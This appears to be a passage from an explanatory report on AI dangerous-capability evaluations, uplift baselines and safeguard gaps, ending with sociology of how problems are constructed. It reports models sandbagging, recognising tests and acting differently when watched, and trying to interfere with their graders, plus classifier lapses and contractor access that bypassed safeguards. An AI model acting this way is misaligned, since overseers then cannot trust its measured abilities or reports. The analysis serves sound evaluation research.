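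Testing many capabilities can raise the chance of at least one false all-clear. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 capabilities, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false all-clear. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 64 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections, one of which, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by 20. Ruling out a 1 percent success rate then requires 597 straight failures per capability instead of 299.

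A developer needs this correction if it publishes 20 separate verdicts and wants all of them to be right, but not if it makes only the single claim that the model has none of the 20 capabilities. That claim is false if even one capability is present, and the test for that capability already has at most a 5 percent chance of missing it.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, because strict ones can hide real risks. These studies usually start by assuming that the model doesn't help, so a stricter standard makes it harder to conclude that it does. This looks like the opposite of the advice for a test of absence, where a stricter standard makes it harder to conclude that a capability is absent. The paper also recommends that studies have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that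 would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant difference, researchers should have to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

### Why more trials stop helping

All of these methods assume that a model with the capability would sometimes show it. Suppose that evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a capability. They also think that, if it does, there is a chance h that something about the test would make it fail every time, such as a missing tool. However many failures they see, the chance that the model has the capability can't fall below

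0.30 × h / (0.30 × h + 0.70).

If h is 20 percent, this floor is 7.9 percent. Evaluators who require a chance below 5 percent, as in the earlier example about "cannot rule out", could not rule the capability out even with a million trials. To get below 5 percent, they have to reduce h by improving the test or finding evidence that it works.

### Getting the model's best performance

In 2024, researchers measured how well OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. It succeeded 5 percent of the time on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. As Barnett and Thiergart recount, another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and returns their results. Its success rate rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. More trials under the original conditions would have made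 the 5 percent figure more precise without revealing that the model could do better.

Time and computing budget can affect a test's result as much as tools. If OpenAI had stopped Astra's browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure, because the first working attack took 29 hours.

In a more recent biology test, which Anthropic reported in November 2026, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on scenarios about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model, so someone with better software might get better plans out of the same model.

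Evaluators can also train a model further on the dangerous task, or test a version without safety training, as Anthropic does with its "helpful-only" variant. Barnett and Thiergart accept that further training can bring out abilities that people have examples of, such as exploiting known kinds of flaws. They doubt it would work for abilities no human has, since nobody could write the training examples.

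Evaluators have no general way to tell whether a model has reached its best performance, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability at all. For misuse, though, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. This is feasible against amateurs, particularly if the evaluators can retrain the model and the attackers can't. A government with its own specialists might do better than the evaluators. Evaluators also lose their advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 fell short of even this lower standard.

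Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on a chosen measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors they insert into a company's code each month. This definition and the view that capability evaluations don't produce upper bounds are closer than they sound. An AI company may know exactly which tools its internal coding model will have next month, so it can test with those tools, but nobody knows which tools everyone who might ever use a model will have.

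Evaluators can check their elicitation with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. In Kaur's illustrative example, a procedure finds the capability in 90 percent of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of models that don't, so one negative result favours absence by 9 to 1. If the false-alarm rate were 85 percent instead, a negative result would favour absence by only 1.5 to 1. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Without that rate, readers can't tell how strongly a negative result supports absence.

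### Whether the model tried

A positive control doesn't help much if the tested model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, and the reference model doesn't. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier research on sandbagging, which found that leading models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some have done so as part of unprompted scheming.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who fake memory loss, and sometimes detect the faking with multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this test to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model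 that always picks the second option would also score about 25, so the test couldn't distinguish it from one that knows nothing.

Another method adds small random changes to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the changes have disrupted something that was limiting its performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model that can make every distinction the evaluator makes can imitate a weaker model perfectly, and that more intensive testing of the same kind won't expose the imitation. Behavioural tests therefore give no upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, which is a reason to look for methods like this one.

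To hold back only on tests, a model has to recognise them, and recent models often do. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, when checked on whether they respect warnings, the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

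All six OpenAI models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so recognising a test didn't make them look safer. Their scores seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, and in 22.8 percent of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompts, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its score and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

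*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that fits this pattern. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

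Both experiments measured how models behave, not what they can do, so they don't show that any model hid a dangerous ability. But they suggest a way for a capability test to fail without deception. If a model thinks a hacking exercise is a test of restraint, it may not try hard, and the evaluators could mistake its low effort for a lack of skill.

Anthropic has published evidence on both sides. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. In July, it reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5. That is reassuring, but it is also a negative result, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the monitoring would have detected sandbagging if it had occurred.

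The signs of awareness have since become stronger. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct any of the test scores for the effect of awareness.

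### How long a negative result lasts

A negative result applies to one model used with the tools available when it was tested. Barnett and Thiergart note that benchmark scores often rise steadily even when the model stays the same, because people find better ways to use the model. A company that keeps control of its model can test it again and add safeguards if the result changes. Once the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, so the claim that the capability is absent has to remain true with every tool invented later.

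Newer models are a separate problem, since a verdict on one model doesn't cover its successor. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. If this trend continues, evaluators can estimate how much time they have:

time left = doubling time × log₂(length of the dangerous task / length of the longest task models can do now).

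Suppose that a dangerous operation would take a human expert 60 hours, that the best current model can do 15-hour tasks, and that the length of task models can do doubles every four months. Models would then be expected to reach 60-hour tasks in eight months. But if poor elicitation has hidden half of the model's ability and it can already do 30-hour tasks, they would get there in four. The error halves the time for preparing safeguards, even though 30 hours is still well short of 60.

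OpenAI's verdict on automated AI research changed even faster. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Running the old test again may not solve the problem, because tests become outdated too. According to Infobae, OpenAI says a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* similarly reports that Anthropic, in its October filing for a stock market listing, expects that its evaluations could become less effective as its models improve, and says models have already tried to interfere with the systems that grade them. A second negative result from the same test may therefore be weaker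 evidence than the first.

### When several weak results are enough

Developers rarely rely on a single test, and several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. Suppose each of four tests would catch only half of the models that have a capability. One negative result, as in the earlier example, lowers a 30 percent chance only to about 18 percent. If the tests miss for unrelated reasons, four negative results lower it to 2.6 percent, which meets the 5 percent standard for ruling the capability out.

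Now suppose that each test still catches half of the capable models, but that 20 percent of capable models would recognise and deliberately fail all four. Four negative results then lower the chance that the model is capable only to 8.5 percent, and adding more tests of the same kind could never bring it below 7.9 percent. Combining several weak results therefore works when the results could go wrong in different ways. Even tests as different as a written exam, a simulated attack and an uplift study share a flaw if they all use the same poor scaffolding or if the model can recognise them all. Evidence from outside the tests, such as what real users manage to do with the model, is more useful because it is less likely to share that flaw.

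RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which judges how its models behave by combining fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits by AI agents. OpenAI considers the combination more convincing than any one method. The audits find failures that the fixed tests miss, but they don't show how common those failures are, so they can't replace the other methods.

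Failing an easy test is also better evidence that a capability is absent than narrowly failing a hard one. If a model can't write a short working program, slightly better scaffolding is very unlikely to let it take over a company's network. That conclusion would be wrong only if elicitation improved by a very large amount or the model failed the test deliberately. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how developers lose this evidence as newer models pass the easy tests and testing moves on to harder ones.

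Anthropic's November verdict that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a case of the harder kind. Besides the low feasibility scores, the company reported that the model often cited only superficially relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict, mostly because the improvement over earlier models was modest, but he wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have changed it. His request matters for any argument from combined evidence, because adding results doesn't strengthen a claim that no result could have counted against. The findings from the expert exercise also came from the same teams using the same troublesome tools, so they are not fully independent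 of one another.

A developer can sometimes make a safety case without claiming that a capability is absent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for an AI coding agent that might deliberately underperform. If it did, every statement about its capability would be wrong by an amount nobody can measure. The case therefore relies on inspecting the code the agent writes and on physical safeguards that work the same way however capable the agent is.

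## Assumptions about attackers, baselines and safeguards

A developer can correctly assess what a model can do and still misjudge how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on who uses the model, what they could have done without it, and which safeguards they face. System cards and risk reports have to make assumptions about all three, and these assumptions can affect the conclusions about risk more than the test scores do.

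### Which attacker

CSIS uses a ladder comparison in which a gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A gate's height reflects how hard it is to reach, regardless of how much damage the harm would do. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people take that route, or makes them much faster, more reliable or harder to detect.

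Suppose a model gives excellent advice on making a pathogen. For simplicity, assume that an actor succeeds only if they know what to do and have the laboratory, materials and practical skill to do it.

| Actor | Chance of knowing what to do, without and with the model | Chance of having the means | Overall chance, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 2%, 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million, 60 in a million |
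| Equipped laboratory with no specialist | 5%, 60% | 50% | 2.5%, 30% |
| State programme with specialists | 90%, 95% | 90% | 81%, 85.5% |

The model makes the laboratory dangerous but leaves novices almost as harmless as before, unless a great many of them try. The state programme gains a little, since it already employs people who know what to do. A company would see a thirtyfold jump if it tested only novices on their knowledge, and hardly any change if it tested only state specialists. In either case it would not have tested the laboratory, where the model makes the most difference.

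Some recent work in biology fits the middle row. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models of genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, synthesised nearly 300 and found that 16 worked. They needed expert staff, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening. CSIS finds it hard to argue from this that novices will soon make bioweapons, but thinks such tools may strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider. It also cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists and industry.

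In cybersecurity, AI narrows the differences between attackers because nearly everything they need is digital and a model can supply most of it. Anthropic examined 832 banned accounts and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that the old ways of distinguishing high-risk from low-risk actors no longer work as well. A threat model that ranks hackers by skill may therefore go out of date sooner than one that ranks biologists by equipment.

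The attackers a policy describes may also differ from the people a company finds. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company's five case studies of possible biological misuse involved working scientists, who had disguised the purpose of their research. Scientists already have most of the expertise that a novice would need to gain. Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, and it could not be certain whether anyone intended harm. These cases don't show that novices are rare, since a company mostly finds the misuse that its monitoring looks for.

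Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when making known weapons, which they could make anyway, but could gain a lot when making novel ones. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this distinction. He argues that making a task much easier still matters, and that defining a group as well-resourced already assumes it can do the task.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimates the risk of a catastrophe with a novel weapon by multiplying three probabilities. Each threat actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making a well-resourced attempt, and each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than Covid. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500 per actor, and multiplying the low ones gives 1 in 200,000. Mowshowitz quotes an overall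 range of 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which is consistent with ten actors. With thirty actors, the high end would be about 1 in 17 at the same percentages. Mowshowitz asks how many actors there are, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides.

Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether a developer compared several attackers and chose the most worrying one, or tested the first one it thought of.

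### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated alternative. If p₀ is the chance of success with the alternative and p₁ the chance with the model, evaluators can report

difference = p₁ − p₀, or ratio = p₁ / p₀.

The ratio and the difference can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In the table above, the novice has the largest ratio, 30, and the smallest difference, 58 in a million. The laboratory has a ratio of 12 but a difference of 27.5 percentage points. The earlier formula for added risk uses the difference, which is the better guide to harm.

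*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Michelle Vaccaro and three colleagues at MIT, nevertheless proposes the ratio as the main measure. It has no units, so researchers can compare a test scored in correct answers with one scored in tasks per hour. The ratio is also infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, and Vaccaro and her colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

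A small study can raise that flag by chance. If all 20 people in a comparison group fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If one of 20 people with the model succeeded, the ratio of the two success rates would be infinite, even though a difference of one person is weak evidence that the model helps.

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to have at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model working alone. The last group shows whether people contribute anything. If people with ordinary tools score 20, people with the model score 40 and the model alone scores 50, the uplift ratio is 2, but people with the model still do worse than the model alone, perhaps because they overrule good advice. An attacker who copied out the model's answers would score 50, so in this case comparing only the two groups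 of people would understate the threat.

Most published studies fall short of this design. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found undersized samples, missing comparison groups and methods too different to compare. They add that red-teaming reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. A tester may get an alarming answer from a model without anyone checking whether the same answer was easy to find online.

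Investigators of real attacks use "uplift" differently. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of the attack. This is closer to what people care about than a score on a plan. But investigators can't observe the same actor carrying out the same attack without AI, so they have to judge how much harm it would have caused.

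### The choice of baseline

The baseline is the alternative that a model is compared with, and evaluators can choose from several. In an invented example, 15 percent of novices write a workable plan with a new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 14 points | 15 |
| Internet search | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
| Last year's model | 10% | 5 points | 1.5 |
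| Best rival model | 14% | 1 point | 1.07 |

A company could truthfully announce a fifteenfold uplift or practically none, depending on what it compares the model with. If the comparison group has no tools, the uplift credited to the model includes information that any library holds. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore give their comparison group search engines, documentation and other common resources. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page, so researchers have to decide whether "internet only" includes it. Researchers can also compare the new model with last year's to see what has changed since the developer's last release, or with a rival's to see what holding back the new model would achieve.

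Marginal risk is the added danger a model poses compared with what is already available. CSIS recommends assessing a version of this, the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already possesses, and likens the approach to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This comparison is difficult because each model release adds to the tools actors possess.

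In a hypothetical case, two companies take turns releasing models, and each considers a release safe if it raises an attacker's success rate to no more than 1.25 times the rate with the best model already out. If every new model raises the rate by a factor of 1.2, each release counts as safe even though the increases compound.

| Available to attackers | Success rate | Ratio to the best earlier model | Ratio to internet search |
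|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 2.0% | – | 1.0 |
| 1st release | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5th release | 5.0% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10th release | 12.4% | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Both companies follow their rule every time, yet after ten releases an attacker is six times as likely to succeed. Limiting the difference to one percentage point per release would stop the seventh release but allow the first six, by which time the success rate would have tripled.

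The case for marginal comparison is still good, because withholding a model can only prevent harm that would not have happened anyway. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one deprives biologists and security teams of a useful tool and protects nobody. It may make things worse if users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly accepts this argument. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and must announce the adjustment. The framework's biology threshold, however, uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

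The marginal-risk argument weakens when every company uses it. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. If both withdrew their models, attackers would have to go back to internet search. Each company's marginal risk can therefore be zero even though the industry as a whole adds a great deal of risk. A regulator who could act on both companies should use a different baseline from the one either company uses.

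A company that compares its model with a rival's may also be using a baseline that its own previous release helped to raise. Mowshowitz lists several ways Anthropic says its work speeds up other developers. They train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude in their own development, pick up research as it spreads, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible and profitable. He adds that competitors push harder when they are behind.

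Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. Reporting both is probably the best approach available, provided the absolute figure uses the same baseline from one report to the next. A reader could then see total risk rising even if each increase was small.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about novices and AI in a laboratory comes from the 153-person randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the summer of 2025, novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a workflow for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the leading AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent)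 in the internet group.

Because there were so few successes, a rough calculation from these counts can only place the AI group's true success rate between about a fifth of the internet group's and nearly three times it, at 95 percent confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that a study should be able to detect. With a baseline success rate of 6.6 percent, a study needs about 55 people per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting that uplift, and this trial had enough. For the same chance of detecting a doubling, it would have needed more than 500 per group. At its actual size, the chance was only about one in four. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as successful at the whole workflow, but weak evidence that they did not double novices' success.

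The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group with the internet alone. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling, and the pooling was done after the fact, the estimate is more a reason to run a larger trial than a measurement of the effect.

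Anthropic cites an uplift figure of 1.42 from a study of 2025 models. Mowshowitz says he is not very worried by uplift of this size. He says that AI will speed up nearly all mental work, and that he worries about gains of ten times or more, or about people doing what they previously couldn't do at all. But small gains can compound over a long procedure. If an attacker has to complete three tasks in a row and each becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

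The trial is much weaker evidence about today's models. To cite it as evidence that a model from late 2026 doesn't help novices, a developer has to assume that newer models are no better at guiding laboratory work than those of mid-2025. That would be a strange assumption, because developers advertise the newer models as far better at science, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. The earlier doubt about written tests still applies, since the models of 2025 already did well on biology exams and novices who used them still mostly failed at laboratory work.

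Trials like this take months to organise, and by then developers have moved on. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores:

predicted U = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + βₙ × (score on benchmark n).

Researchers would estimate the weights β from models that have already been through human trials, and save new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit. With five benchmarks, they would need trials on more than five models to both estimate the weights and check them. Laboratory trials have covered far fewer models than that. Saturated benchmarks would also be useless for this, because their scores would stay flat even if uplift kept rising.

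### The surroundings of an attack

Whether an attacker can use a model's advice also depends on obstacles outside the model. In biology, one obstacle is order screening by companies that synthesise DNA. CSIS counts this screening among the barriers worth preserving, but reports that the US government's updated screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. An AI developer that rates biological risk as low partly because attackers can't easily obtain materials is relying on a safeguard run by other companies.

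In cybersecurity, the resistance comes from the network's defenders. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

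The institute also said that the simulation has no active defenders or defensive software and does not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. For these reasons, the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview was able to attack well-defended systems.

Because of this omission, the simulation may overstate the threat to a particular well-guarded target and still be a fair warning about crime in general. If each step carried a 5 percent chance that defenders would notice the intruder and lock it out, only 19 percent of otherwise successful attacks would survive all 32 steps. Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 30 percent to about 6 percent. That would be somewhat reassuring for a single company, but a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs could attack a hundred of them and expect to get into about six, with little extra effort because the model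 does the work.

Evaluators also make assumptions about the test environment. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, some tests that developers believed were isolated in 2026 were not, and in one case Anthropic took roughly three months to notice.

### Safeguards that were not running

A developer may conclude that a model has a dangerous capability and still rate the risk as low because safeguards limit what users can get from it. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an example. Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold and could save even experts substantial time, but Anthropic described the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". The protections included classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. If the classifiers failed, Anthropic would have to revise the risk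 rating but not the capability finding.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August describes a lapse in this protection, and The Next Web gives the details. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker, and Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of them.

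An average block rate would hide a gap like this. If classifiers stop 99 percent of the dangerous requests they see, and 1 percent of dangerous requests never reach them, they still stop about 98 percent overall, but they stop none from an attacker who works as a contractor. A claim about safeguards therefore has to hold for the least protected route an attacker could take. Anthropic later wrote that its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a risk surface.

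The cause was a software flag intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Developers often argue that layers of protection make up for one another's failures. If blocking misses 1 dangerous request in 100, a later review of the logs misses 1 in 10, and the two fail independently, only 1 in 1,000 should escape both. Here, one setting disabled both layers. It also made the fault hard to notice, because the log is empty both when a classifier is off and when it detects no misuse. Regularly sending a harmless test message through every route, one that should trigger an alert, would distinguish the two cases.

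After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

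This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 would have missed. If it overlooked half of all dangerous conversations, it would have about a 6 percent chance of missing all four. Anthropic also argues that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument relies on an assumption about the attacker, and Mowshowitz objects that someone who lacks only one thing, such as the equipped laboratory with no specialist, might need only one good answer.

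Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. It raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk from very low to low but not negligible, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026).

Developers put most of their testing effort into a different weakness, whether someone can trick a running classifier. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entries in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past its biological classifiers. The system took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. That should help the company find weaknesses before attackers do. But if attackers can build something similar, a classifier's survival through months of human testing was weaker evidence than it seemed. No amount of such testing would have revealed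 the contractor gap. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided them entirely rather than tricked them.

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken any model weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without any classifiers, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security standard still treats attacks by nation-states as out of scope. The risk rating therefore assumes that a thief would be less capable than the attackers who might gain most from a novel weapon.

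## How sociologists study the making of problems, and what this shows about AI risk claims

Before a developer can rate a danger, someone has to decide that it should be tracked. OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion in 2023 and dropped them in 2025. AI systems presumably did not become less persuasive in between, so a reader might conclude that OpenAI's priorities changed while the danger stayed the same. Sociologists have reasoned this way about drugs and child abuse since the 1970s. In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch pointed out that such reasoning questions people's claims about a problem but takes for granted that the problem itself stayed the same, a weakness that also affects arguments about AI.

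### Problems as claims

Most early studies of a social problem started from a harmful condition, such as poverty or alcoholism, and looked for its causes and remedies. *Social Problems and the Contextual Compromise* (Hier, 2019) traces a different view to the 1920s, when some sociologists argued that a condition becomes a social problem only once people judge it to be bad. In 1971 Herbert Blumer described social problems as a form of collective behaviour that goes through five stages. People notice a condition, the issue becomes respectable enough for public debate, supporters and opponents mobilise, officials adopt a plan, and the people who carry out the plan change it. An issue can fail at any stage, however harmful the condition is.

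Kitsuse and Spector (1973), in *Social Problems: A Re-Formulation*, turned this into a definition. A social problem is the process by which people, through grievances and claims, define a "putative condition" as a problem. "Putative" means supposed, so the researcher studies the petitions, testimony and news stories, and leaves open whether the condition exists or does any harm. They also described four stages. First, a group turns its complaint into a public issue. Second, an official body recognises the complaint and sets up a procedure to deal with it. Third, people complain about the procedure. Fourth, some of them give up on the officials and build their own alternatives.

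In their 1977 book, *Constructing Social Problems*, the same two sociologists wrote that there had never been a sociology of social problems. They meant that researchers had no shared definition and picked their topics according to their own values. Claims-making, or how people get a condition recognised as a problem, gave the field a common subject. Researchers could use the same method to study campaigns against river pollution and against witches. In *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, Schneider still considers this approach the most analytically sound.

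The approach does not imply that the harm is imaginary, though it is easy to misread it that way. Hier points out that Spector and Kitsuse never said so, and that in 1973 they called it an empirical question whether certain types of conditions are associated with certain types of claims. They did argue that people may complain about a harmless condition or fail to complain about a harmful one.

*Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims* divides claims into grounds, warrants and conclusions, which closely match Toulmin's data, warrant and claim. Toulmin's terms help a reader judge whether the evidence supports a claim, while a constructionist wants to know why an audience accepted it. Even false grounds can help explain that, as long as the audience believed them.

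In a 1988 article, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk added that problems compete for scarce public attention. Newspapers, legislatures, courts and charities can each deal with only so many problems at once, and they are more likely to take up dramatic or new ones. If a committee holds 20 hearings a year and 400 groups ask for one, 380 groups will fail even if all the complaints are equally serious. The amount of public attention a danger gets is therefore weak evidence of how large it is or whether it has grown.

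### The 1985 argument

Steve Woolgar arrived at McGill University in 1979. He had been studying how scientists produce facts, and McGill asked him to teach a course on social problems, a field he didn't know. Dorothy Pawluch, then a graduate student, was his teaching assistant. They noticed a common form of argument in the studies they read for the course and in others, and criticised it in a 1985 paper, "Ontological Gerrymandering".

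Spector and Kitsuse's example of marijuana shows how the argument works:

1. Marijuana did not change.
2. Attitudes to marijuana changed.
3. Something that stays the same can't explain a change.
4. So the new attitudes must have a social explanation, such as the interests of the groups involved.

The argument depends on the premise that marijuana did not change, because otherwise people might have changed their minds in response to the drug. But "marijuana did not change" is a claim about the world, just as "marijuana is dangerous" is. The sociologist explains what campaigners and officials say by their circumstances, but doesn't explain his own statement that way. This is called ontological gerrymandering. Ontology is the study of what exists, and gerrymandering means drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. The sociologist draws a boundary around the statements that are open to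 doubt and leaves his own outside it.

Woolgar concedes in 2022 that the marijuana example has become weaker, because people now say that the drug itself has changed since the 1970s. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, mentions hydroponic growing, efforts to raise the content of THC (the main intoxicant) and lacing with other drugs, any of which could give health authorities more reason to worry. A rise in strength after the 1970s doesn't refute what Spector and Kitsuse wrote in 1977 about earlier years, but anyone who repeated their argument about the last fifty years would probably be starting from a false premise.

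Woolgar and Pawluch also criticised Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of child abuse. Pfohl described child beating as an age-old practice that people had regarded as necessary discipline until reformers, and later doctors, redefined it as abuse. He treated "discipline" and "abuse" as labels with a history, but "child beating" as a plain description of something that had stayed the same.

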